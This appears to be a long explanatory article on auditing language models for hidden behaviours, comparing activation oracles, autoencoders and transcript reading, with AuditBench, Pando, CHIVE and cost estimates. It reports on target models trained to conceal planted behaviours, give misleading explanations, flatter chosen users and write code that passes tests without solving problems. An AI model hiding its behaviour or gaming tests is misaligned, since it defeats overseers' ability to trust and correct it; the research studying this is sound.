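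This is the best result for an activation tool in an auditing game, but the conditions were favourable. The natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the target, which had learned from the invented documents. The researchers also trained it at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. A version trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models, and someone investigating an unknown behaviour wouldn't know which layer to choose. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. When agents could search only the documents from the first training stage, they did well without it.

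### Asking questions about activations

A natural language autoencoder describes whatever it can from an activation. An activation oracle answers a particular question about one. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build an oracle by giving a copy of the target extra training. Software records the target's activations on some text and inserts them at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, next to a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation **h** from an early layer becomes

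**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ × **v** ÷ ‖**v**‖

where **v** is the target's activation and ‖ ‖ means length. If **h** is (3, 4), its length is 5. If **v** is (0, 20), software shortens it to (0, 5) before adding it, and the result is (3, 9). This rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of any size.

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions hidden from the oracle, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and some require predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. The researchers then tested the oracle on models that others had trained to keep secrets. "Taboo" models give hints about a word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation method. On models that follow a coded instruction without revealing it, the scores were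 59% and 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of the three kinds of secret.

The third kind was the user's gender. The Gemma models tested came from the same project as the model in Kempf and colleagues' comparison, whose hidden assumption both methods missed. A simpler oracle, trained only on questions about system prompts, got the gender right 91% of the time with its best training setting and 65% with the second best. This supports Kempf and colleagues' suspicion that the target's internals could reveal the assumption. But the researchers asked about gender directly, so an investigator would already have to suspect an assumption of this kind to check it this way. They also used whichever of two wordings worked better on a separate set of prompts.

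Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and give an answer even when their confidence is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may also get the right answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation. The investigator could have read that text directly. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and recorded activations on prompts that contained only a name. Oracles for three open models gave the right favourite food, sport or other attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. The information must have come from the models' weights, but the answers were wrong too often for an investigator to rely on them.

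### AuditBench

Secret words are easy to test but unlike most behaviour that worries developers. The 14 behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted in Llama 3.3 70B are more realistic. They include flattery, opposition to AI regulation, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The researchers used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 targets.

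The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge found the planted behaviour among them. Each condition had 896 runs, with 16 attempts on each of 56 targets.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
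| None, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Target continues many varied raw texts | 58.0% |
| Target writes many varied user messages | 53.2% |
| Target continues many responses that the tool has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier conversations with the target | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, though they require more control over the prompt than an ordinary chat window gives. In each, a second language model writes up to 100 different prompts at once, and the agent receives all the results. The same techniques scored only 34.5% to 35.0% when the agent had to write the prompts itself, so much of the advantage may come from seeing more of the target's output. The autoencoder and oracle tools returned results for 50 fixed, generic prompts, such as a question about the model's goal, and none of the activation tools used a second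 model to write prompts.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with some targets. For one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about specific laws. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

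None of the activation tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had this model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Generic prompts don't involve Anthropic researchers, so activations recorded on them may have contained little about the behaviour.

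The conversations behind the summaries suited few of the behaviours, so the summaries' poor result may not count against reading transcripts in general. Another agent had held about 318 conversations with each target, using standard scenarios mostly about high-stakes sabotage, and a judge kept the 50 that looked most concerning or bizarre. With these summaries, the investigator more often recognised a model that gave in to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but less often recognised one preoccupied with animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). A more varied set of conversations might have produced a different average.

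### Why accurate tools can fail to help an agent

A tool can return relevant evidence and still not help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that agents underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could write the beginning of the target's response, they often chose words that the target would probably have used anyway.

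Agents can also rely too much on a tool. Agents that read the conversation summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering the target towards honesty made it confess to faults it didn't have, and agents pursued the false confessions. Because an investigator has limited time, a tool that produces plausible but wrong leads can do more harm than one that produces nothing.

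The third difficulty is turning evidence into a hypothesis. One target model wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder tool returned a feature for input and output formats in competitive programming, which is close to the right subject, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The feature's name would have made sense to someone who already suspected cheating on tests, but the feature would also be active in many harmless models. Agents can misread text in the same way. When another model grew more and more peppy, the summaries described this directly, but agents reported it as sycophancy.

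Sheshadri and colleagues write that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might have written questions about test cases. But it might also have written better prompts for ordinary chat, so these results don't show whether the advantage of the black-box tools would shrink or grow.

### How the method of planting changes the result

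The two ways of planting a behaviour in AuditBench gave very different results. Some target models learned the behaviour from 40,000 invented documents about a model that had it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. To make the behaviour harder to uncover by questioning, the researchers then trained the targets on responses that did not reveal it. A stronger version of this training also penalised examples of confessions.

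Models trained on documents with the milder concealment training were the easiest to investigate, with an average success rate of 51.3% across tools. Activation tools raised success on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, so a test that used only this group would have found the tools useful. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations with the milder concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on demonstration-trained ones. The latter were the hardest to investigate. Success on them averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

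Some planted behaviours are probably easy to read from a model's activations because narrow training changes those activations even on unrelated text. For a taboo model with the secret word "moon", an investigator can look for a concept that is active when the model begins to respond but appears nowhere in the conversation. This works only if training leaves such a trace, and Szablewski and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixing unrelated examples into the training data weakened it.

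Researchers directly tested the effect of training, using 61 small models of about a billion parameters each. Each model had one of three harmless habits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. A language model that read ordinary samples of their output almost never guessed the habit. Activation oracles and three other activation methods sometimes revealed it, but their success varied greatly between models with the same habit.

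The most realistic method worked the habit into the developers' original training data instead of adding a separate training stage at the end. Models made this way were often harder to read, as were models from a different family that learned the habit by imitating another altered model's responses. Otherwise, no ranking of the methods held across habits, tools and types of model. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders but left them out of the main results because they gave too little valid signal. Models this small may differ from large ones, but the study makes it hard to assume that success on one planted behaviour predicts success on another.

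Planting can also produce behaviour that nobody intended, and a language model found one such case by reading transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues had the model read 11,060 of their agents' investigations and flag anything odd besides the planted behaviours. It flagged 2,240 in which the target had continued past its own response and written a reply from the user. All but five of these involved the models with the stronger concealment training. The cause was a mistake in that training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's response. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

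### When the target's explanations are misleading

An activation tool can appear useful in an auditing game only because nobody asked the target model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Pando* by varying what the target says about itself. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, each input lists ten facts about a request to an AI system, and the rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk.

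A third of the models learned to explain their answers by the true rule. Another third learned to give a confident explanation based on facts that the rule doesn't use, such as the user's trust score. The rest learned only to answer. An investigator, in this case a language model, received ten inputs with the target's answers and at most one further kind of information. It wrote down what it thought the rule was, and a second language model applied this rule to the other 90 inputs. These are some of the average accuracies, with margins of about two points either way:

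| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The target's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

When the target explained itself faithfully, asking it worked best. When it gave no explanation or a misleading one, the most useful additions were gradients and relevance patching, which is a refinement of gradients. A gradient measures how much the target's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the numbers representing part of the input changed slightly. Features from a sparse autoencoder did not help in any of the three conditions. Neither did the logit lens, which converts an activation from a middle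 layer into a prediction of the next word.

Zhong and colleagues then examined what each method's scores depended on. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching and 2% for the logit lens. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation was explained by which of the ten facts was being scored. All ten facts are in the input, so the model represents all of them, whether or not it uses them. A method that lists what the model represents will therefore include the user's trust score even when it doesn't affect the answer.

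A simple program that had only the ten examples, and knew the rule was a decision tree, averaged 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, close to the results with gradients. The language model could therefore have made some of the same gains by reasoning better about the examples, without looking inside the target. However, relevance patching was clearly better than the program at identifying which facts mattered, and an investigator may care more about that than about exact thresholds.

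Pando also gives a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

I is the information, measured in nats, that the tool's output adds about the target's answer beyond what the examples, the target's explanation and the new input provide. The answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries 0.69 nats. If a tool adds 0.02 nats, it can improve the best possible prediction by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the investigator could work out from the text, I is zero and the best possible prediction does not improve, though an imperfect investigator might still benefit from having a pattern pointed out.

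### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Pando's rules are artificial, and its models are small. CHIVE, the pipeline that Karvonen and colleagues built for *Would this change your answer?*, studies behaviour that nobody planted. It produced the example near the start in which Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function. It works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations.
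2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the target responds another 30 times and a judge answers the same question about every response.
4. **Verify.** Further judges decide whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

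When the random-number function's parameters were named "max" and "min", 26 of 30 responses wrongly gave roughly the value of "max" as the top of the range. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" cut that number to 1. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The agent concluded that Gemma relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

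The researchers turned these experiments into a test. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It estimates the probability that the claim is true. To avoid borderline cases, true claims come from edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points, such as renaming the parameters, which changed it by 83. False claims come from edits that changed it by at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigating agent had thought each of those edits worth trying.

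Some predictors had only the transcript, while others could also call an activation tool up to five times. The table gives their scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The score is the chance that a predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
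|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B, and with more tool calls or more tokens per call. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this brought no gain, so poor instructions are unlikely to explain the result.

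Training on the results of edits did help. Two Qwen models trained on tens of thousands of these results became much better at predicting the effect of new edits on their own behaviour, and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. This improvement doesn't seem to require special access to their own internals. When the researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on the same data about Qwen, the Llama model predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as the Qwen model did, and the reverse experiment gave the same result.

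### Why descriptions of activations seldom reveal causes

A claim in CHIVE connects a detail of the prompt to a behaviour. The tools usually described both, but not the connection. For 479 claims about edits that did change the behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues searched the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for a statement that the detail caused the behaviour. They found such a statement for three claims, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions of every token, not just the tokens the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

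In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch but didn't name a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only once, as the default setting of an unrelated tool. When the researchers changed the default, Gemma stopped choosing "xqc", so it must have copied the name from there. However, the descriptions at the tokens for "xqc" were about giving examples of famous streamers. They were reasonable, since xQc is a famous streamer, but they suggested the wrong cause. With the transcript alone, the predictor had identified where the name came from and gave the true claim a probability of 0.56. Adding the descriptions lowered that to 0.32.

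A description of one activation covers what the model represents at one point in the text. Many different causes can lead to the same representation, and identifying the right one requires knowing what would happen if something were different. Gradients helped in Pando, where features failed, because gradients estimate the effect of a change. CHIVE did not include gradients, so we don't know whether they would help with natural behaviour.

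The descriptions did contain weaker clues. A judge found at least one clue supporting the proposed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by just 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the predictor could already read. When the predictor found no sign of a connection, it tended to predict that the edit would have no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect.

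Sometimes the absence of a concept was informative. Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that the chatbot must reply in natural language. From the transcript alone, its estimate was 0.50. It lowered this to 0.25 because none of the feature descriptions mentioned that some models can't generate text. Gemma still recommended the wrong kind of model when the prompt was changed, so the lower estimate was more accurate.

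### Explaining a behaviour and discovering one

Predictors in CHIVE could read activations but not change them, because steering would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. CHIVE's result therefore applies to tools that only read activations. The ability to change activations is one of the main advantages of access to a model's internals. In the steering experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers found the responsible feature by changing activations and observing what happened.

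The choice of behaviours also favours the transcript. A language model had to notice each behaviour in the responses before CHIVE could investigate it, so the test includes nothing that such a reader would miss. Each behaviour also had to be common and have a cause that someone could remove by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to make that edit would simply make it. They see their test as a substitute for cases where nobody can, such as whether an unwritten suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. A tool that fails on the checkable cases deserves less trust on the others. The two kinds of case may still differ, though, because a reader can see the word "max" in a transcript but cannot see an unwritten suspicion.

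Supporters of activation tools often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which an investigator then tests by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. Both models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every behaviour.

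This is less damaging than it may seem, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and could have emphasised the relevant details without meaning to. An investigator with five plausible explanations also has to choose between them, and the tool's output may give a reason to check a particular one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a model that answered an English message in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to the user as Russian well before the response began, and the researchers say it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation. However, anyone who read the response could already see that the model had answered in Russian.

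## What each method costs

An investigator who has only a target's text can use either method, and so may choose the cheaper one. Which one is cheaper depends largely on how many questions they will ask about the same transcripts.

### A simple cost model

Suppose a language model answers a question by making one call for each of N transcripts. Each call has i input tokens, which cover the transcript and the instructions, and o output tokens. With prices P_in and P_out per token, one question costs

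L = N × (i × P_in + o × P_out)

and Q questions cost Q × L. A question here is anything that needs a fresh reading, such as a comparison with another model.

Feature analysis has a fixed cost F for obtaining an autoencoder and naming its features, and a cost R for running all the transcripts through the reader model once. After that, each question has only a small cost s, mostly for a language model that relabels the top-ranked features and summarises them. The total is F + R + Q × s. The two methods cost the same when Q × L = F + R + Q × s, which gives

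break-even Q = (F + R) ÷ (L − s)

Beyond that number, feature analysis is cheaper. The cost difference also depends on how many models are compared. To compare every pair among ten models, a language model has to read each model's responses nine times, while feature analysis only needs a reader model to process them once.

Q × L is an upper estimate for transcript labelling, because one prompt can contain several questions and an investigator who has stored open-ended behaviour labels can count them again later, much like features. Providers also charge less for text that their systems have processed recently. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists this cached text at a tenth of the normal input price, though the cache lasts only five minutes or an hour.

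### The price of naming features

In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Much of the saving probably came from scoring the labels more cheaply. The older simulation test used about 24,000 input tokens to score a label on five examples, while the newer detection and fuzzing tests used fewer than 800.

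Each label took about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's least expensive current model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so it could write all 1.5 million labels for about $170. The actual cost would be higher, because Haiku also writes reasoning before it answers. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, notes that users can't switch this off.

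Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the cost of labeling 26 features with GPT-4o-mini in 2026. A label cost $0.0002 with a single call and $0.0061 with their 13-call process of testing and revising. At those rates, labeling all 65,536 units in the autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used would cost about $13 with single calls or $400 with the 13-call process. For GPT-5.4, a more expensive model, they project $0.124 per feature, or about $8,100 for the same autoencoder. That is probably too low, since their projection for GPT-4o-mini is only a third of the cost they measured.

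The cost of labelling features depends mostly on the price of the labelling model. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured format for feature labels, estimates that labelling a set of GPT-2 features costs $65 with GPT-4o-mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. The second estimate is about 17 times the first because GPT-4o's token prices are about 17 times higher.

### A worked example

Labelling 10,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each for one question uses 15 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens, assuming each call adds 500 tokens of instructions and produces 500 tokens of output, including reasoning. At Anthropic's standard prices, that costs $4 with Haiku 5.5, $80 with Sonnet 5.5 and $160 with Opus 5.5.

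The estimate for feature analysis assumes that Llama 3.3 70B runs on four rented Nvidia H100 chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices per chip-hour for October: $2.74 in transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At the lower price and an assumed 2,000 tokens per second, running the reader model costs $1.52 per million tokens, or $15 for the whole collection. Each question then needs about 370,000 tokens for relabelling and summarising, based on Jiang and colleagues' experiments. If nine tenths of those tokens are input, each question adds $0.05 with Haiku, $1 with Sonnet or $2 with Opus.

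The table shows the number of questions at which feature analysis first becomes cheaper overall. New labels cost $400, including testing. A new autoencoder adds $760, which covers running 500 million tokens through the reader but not training the autoencoder on the results.

| What the investigator starts with | Cost before the first question | Compared with Haiku | Compared with Sonnet | Compared with Opus |
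|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public autoencoder with usable labels | $15 | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| Public autoencoder that needs new labels | $415 | 106th | 6th | 3rd |
| No autoencoder | $1,176 | 298th | 15th | 8th |

The first row is sensitive to the assumptions. Software that processed 10,000 tokens per second would cut the reader's cost to about $3, making feature analysis cheaper than Haiku from the first question. Anthropic's 50% discount for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer, would delay the break-even point to the eighth question. The last row is less sensitive. Few investigators will ask 300 separate questions about one set of transcripts, so training an autoencoder only to avoid Haiku's fees makes little sense. But an autoencoder can serve many sets of transcripts, which spreads its fixed cost.

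Labelling can cost far more than in the example. *IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a system for detecting AI-generated ideas in long texts, reports spending $66,428 on language-model calls to build a collection of about a million documents. That is about $0.07 per document even at batch rates, or some $660 for 10,000. The project used more expensive models than Haiku, and $40,255 of the total paid for outlines of the documents. A second tool from the project, which processes a document without first having a language model describe its ideas, costs $0.0005 per document, compared with $0.062 for the full system at standard rates. A reader model also saves money this way, because it processes text without writing any.

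### Token counts from real comparisons

Jiang and colleagues published token counts that allow a test of the model. The counts, in millions, cover the three sets of comparisons described earlier:

| Comparison | Reader model | Relabelling and summary | Feature method, total | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
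| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini with and without a notice about testing or production | 6.3 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The totals include the reader model's pass over the text, but not training the autoencoder or writing its original labels. The researchers got the autoencoder and those labels from Goodfire.

In the first row, relabelling and summarising took about 370,000 tokens for each of the three targets, almost the same as the 360,000 for the single pair. The number of tokens needed for another question therefore hardly depended on how many models were involved. The baselines needed 8 to 9 million tokens per target because Gemini had to read all ten models' responses each time.

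Reading the 2.4 million tokens of transcripts three times accounts for 7.2 million tokens, less than a third of what the baselines used. Gemini also had to write out the differences it found, and later steps had to process those descriptions. A realistic estimate of L has to include this intermediate text, which can be longer than the transcripts.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that feature analysis is two to eight times cheaper, but they compare token counts, and the price of a token varies by model. For the single pair, the summarising baseline's 1.7 million tokens would cost $0.85 with Haiku even if all of them were output, while renting four H100s for an hour costs $11. For the three larger comparisons, 25.3 million tokens would cost between $2.50 and $12.70 with Haiku, about the same as renting that hardware for an hour or less. Feature analysis uses fewer tokens, but at these prices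 it may not save money on a small project.

The counts also leave out the judge's check of each hypothesis against every response. If the judge took one hypothesis at a time, it read 72 million tokens to check ten hypotheses for each of the three targets, whichever method proposed them. Adding those tokens to both methods' totals reduces the advantage from about sevenfold or eightfold to 1.3-fold. An investigator could save more tokens by checking a random sample of responses than by switching discovery methods.

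### The price of confirming a cause

A judge's verdict shows that a difference exists, but not what causes it. CHIVE, the pipeline that investigates causes by editing prompts, costs roughly $1 to $2 per investigation with Claude Opus 4.6. Karvonen and colleagues break the cost down as follows:

| Stage | Thorough version | Lighter version |
|---|---|---|
| Screening responses for unexpected behaviour | $0.20 | $0.08 |
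| Editing prompts and measuring the effect | $0.96 | $0.70 |
| Verifying the explanation | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Total | $1.90 | $0.90 |

The thorough version uses five verdicts to verify each explanation, and each verdict requires rereading about 42,000 tokens. The researchers think one verdict would probably be enough, which would save about $0.60. The experiments use about 470,000 input tokens per investigation because the software resends the agent's whole history at every step. Without caching, the experiments would cost about $2.60.

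Running the target costs extra. The edited prompts in one thorough investigation produce 300 to 450 responses of up to 500 tokens each. Karvonen and colleagues ran their targets on their own servers, but if the target were Opus 5.5, at $20 per million output tokens, those responses could cost up to $4.50. Running an expensive target can therefore cost more than running the investigator model.

Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less per token than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens, which cancels the saving. Using a cheaper model as the investigator saves more. Karvonen and colleagues found that models such as Qwen3.5-397B could run successful investigations for less than a tenth of the cost of Opus.

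Investigating ten hypotheses with the original pipeline would cost $10 to $20, several times the $4 cost of having Haiku read all 10,000 transcripts in the example. If half of the hypotheses are false, each confirmed one costs twice as much. A discovery method that costs a few dollars more but produces fewer false hypotheses can easily be cheaper overall.

### Costs that token counts leave out

An investigator who can't get the target's weights can still use a reader model, but somebody has to host it. Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, so it needs at least two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Investigators who analyse the target's own activations also need an autoencoder for each target, so they pay the fixed cost again whenever no public autoencoder exists.

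Hosted services remove the hardware problem but add limits. The Goodfire service that Jiang and colleagues used accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so they chose only shorter texts. Splitting longer texts adds computation. Yan and colleagues cut their Diplomacy games into spans that overlapped by half, so the reader model processed nearly every token twice. Haiku 5.5 accepts a million tokens at once, but its prices rise fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens.

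Storage depends on how much detail the investigator keeps. Yan and colleagues kept only the strongest feature values for each token, 6 billion in all. These fill 36 gigabytes at six bytes each, which is enough for a feature's number and its strength. Keeping every feature's value for each token would take about 30 terabytes. A table that records only whether each of 65,536 features fired in each of 10,000 transcripts fits into 82 megabytes, but it doesn't show where in a transcript a feature fired. To relabel features, the investigator would have to run the reader model on some of the transcripts again to get passages with the tokens where each feature fired marked.

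Human time is often the largest expense. At half a minute per label and $60 an hour, reading 200 feature labels costs $100, far more than running the reader model in the example. Looking for unexpected pairs of features takes longer, since someone has to read the texts in which both are active. Yan and colleagues' method of grouping related features saves some of this time, and so does testing labels automatically. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that their agent takes less than two minutes to reach findings about neurons that had taken a researcher about a day.

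Transcript labelling takes human work too, mostly in writing the instructions. In CHIVE, screening needed more manual effort than any other stage. The screening model flagged behaviours that were uninteresting and too similar when it had only a written scoring guide, so Karvonen and colleagues repeatedly reviewed its choices by hand and built a pool of 185 examples to guide it. Their screening cost of $0.20 doesn't include this work.

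### How cheaper language models shift the balance

In October 2025, Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. A year later, Haiku 5.5 cost a tenth of that, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Willison found that a long prompt used about 1.25 times as many tokens with Haiku 5.5, so the cost of processing the same text fell by closer to eightfold. At the older prices, one question in the worked example would have cost about $32, and feature analysis with a public autoencoder would have been cheaper from the first question instead of the fourth.

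Cheaper models also reduce the cost of naming features, but not the cost of renting hardware for the reader model. Each further price cut raises the break-even point unless the reader becomes cheaper too, which a smaller model could make possible. Jiang and colleagues also tested an autoencoder for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which needs roughly a ninth of the computation per token, but they used it only for searching texts. They acknowledge that autoencoders cost more to run than ordinary text embeddings for searching and clustering.

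Analysing long transcripts has also become affordable. Yan and colleagues' summariser read about 1,800 games of 50,000 tokens each. At current prices, the whole analysis would cost about $30 plus any reasoning tokens, using Haiku 5.5 for the two summarising stages and Opus 5.5 for the final step. About a third of that would go to the second stage, whose prompts of 360,000 tokens fall into Haiku's higher price band. Training the Diplomacy player cost about $30,000, so a developer could repeat the analysis many times during a training run without noticeably increasing the budget.

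## Worked investigations from first signal to confirmed behaviour

### A stray phrase in Tulu-3's answers

Tulu-3 is an open model that the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 8B further on example prompts and responses. The institute published these examples, and Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 of them for pairs of features, one in the prompt and one in the response, that tend to occur together. A dictionary of 65,536 features allows about 4.3 billion such pairs, so many will seem related by chance or for uninteresting reasons. One connection looked strange because responses often activated features for "hope" when their prompts activated features for mathematics, lists or LaTeX.

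The researchers read the examples behind this connection and found mathematics problems whose responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They could not have learned this from the feature names alone, because word problems about people hoping to win a prize might have produced the same pattern. The baseline language model did not find the connection. The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Tulu-3's developers had given to the model that generated the examples. It is unclear whether the developers meant Tulu-3 to learn it.

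So far the finding concerned only the training data. To learn whether and when Tulu-3 itself produces the phrase, Jiang and colleagues compared parts of the data and listed five properties of prompts that might trigger it, including having several parts and featuring a character. The link with characters probably reflects how the developers produced the data. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes having GPT-4o write mathematics and coding problems to suit particular personas, such as a machine learning researcher.

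These properties often occur together in the training data, so counting can't show which of them matters. Jiang and colleagues therefore had a language model write new problems that varied them separately. Each problem had one part, one part with its information set out as a list, or two to three numbered parts. It also had a named character, an unnamed character or no character, which gives nine combinations. The version with a list but only one part is a control that separates the effect of list formatting from the effect of having several parts.

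Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and a character. The pattern partly carried over to coding problems, where the phrase appeared less often if the problem had a single part and no character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the same base model, never produced it. Retraining Tulu-3 without the phrase in its data would be a stricter test, but the exact wording and the known instruction behind it make another explanation unlikely.

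### Trends across five OpenAI models

Jiang and colleagues also studied how OpenAI's models changed from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, this time without any training data. They collected responses from five models to 1,000 chat prompts and kept the features that fired in a larger share of responses with every release. Many features could pass this filter by chance. Five values can come in 120 orders, so a feature with no real trend has a 1 in 120 chance of rising every time, and a dictionary of 65,536 units could produce about 550 such features. The researchers then ranked the rising features by the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-3.5, which moves most chance results down the list, and relabelled the top 50.

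To write the new labels, a language model compared 20 GPT-5 responses that activated a feature with 20 GPT-3.5 responses that didn't. The two sets also differ in every other way that GPT-5 differs from GPT-3.5, so a label could describe a general difference between the models instead of what the feature responds to. The labels are therefore safer to treat as hypotheses about the models than as descriptions of features.

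The researchers took four hypotheses from the feature labels: more hyphenated technical terms, more list-like layouts, more personalised offers of further help, and more nuanced explanations that acknowledge trade-offs. A judge then counted each property in the responses. By its counts, nuanced explanations became more common with every generation, while the personalised offers began with GPT-4.1. Testing the hypotheses on new prompts would have made the evidence stronger.

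The researchers did use new prompts to test one further trend. They found about 70 pairs of prompt and response features whose association grew with each release, and chose one largely out of interest. It linked instructions to stay in character during role-play with poetic descriptions of natural phenomena. After relabelling, this became the hypothesis that newer models, when asked to play a character, increasingly describe objects as if they were alive. GPT-4o wrote 185 role-play prompts, and all five models answered them. A judge found that the behaviour had become more common, with GPT-5 showing it almost every time.

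This confirms the trend in role-play but doesn't show that role-play triggers it. GPT-4o was instructed to write prompts that encourage "immersive storytelling", and the experiment didn't compare the results with ordinary stories. GPT-5 may write this way whenever it writes fiction. A few hundred requests for stories without a role to play would have shown whether it does.

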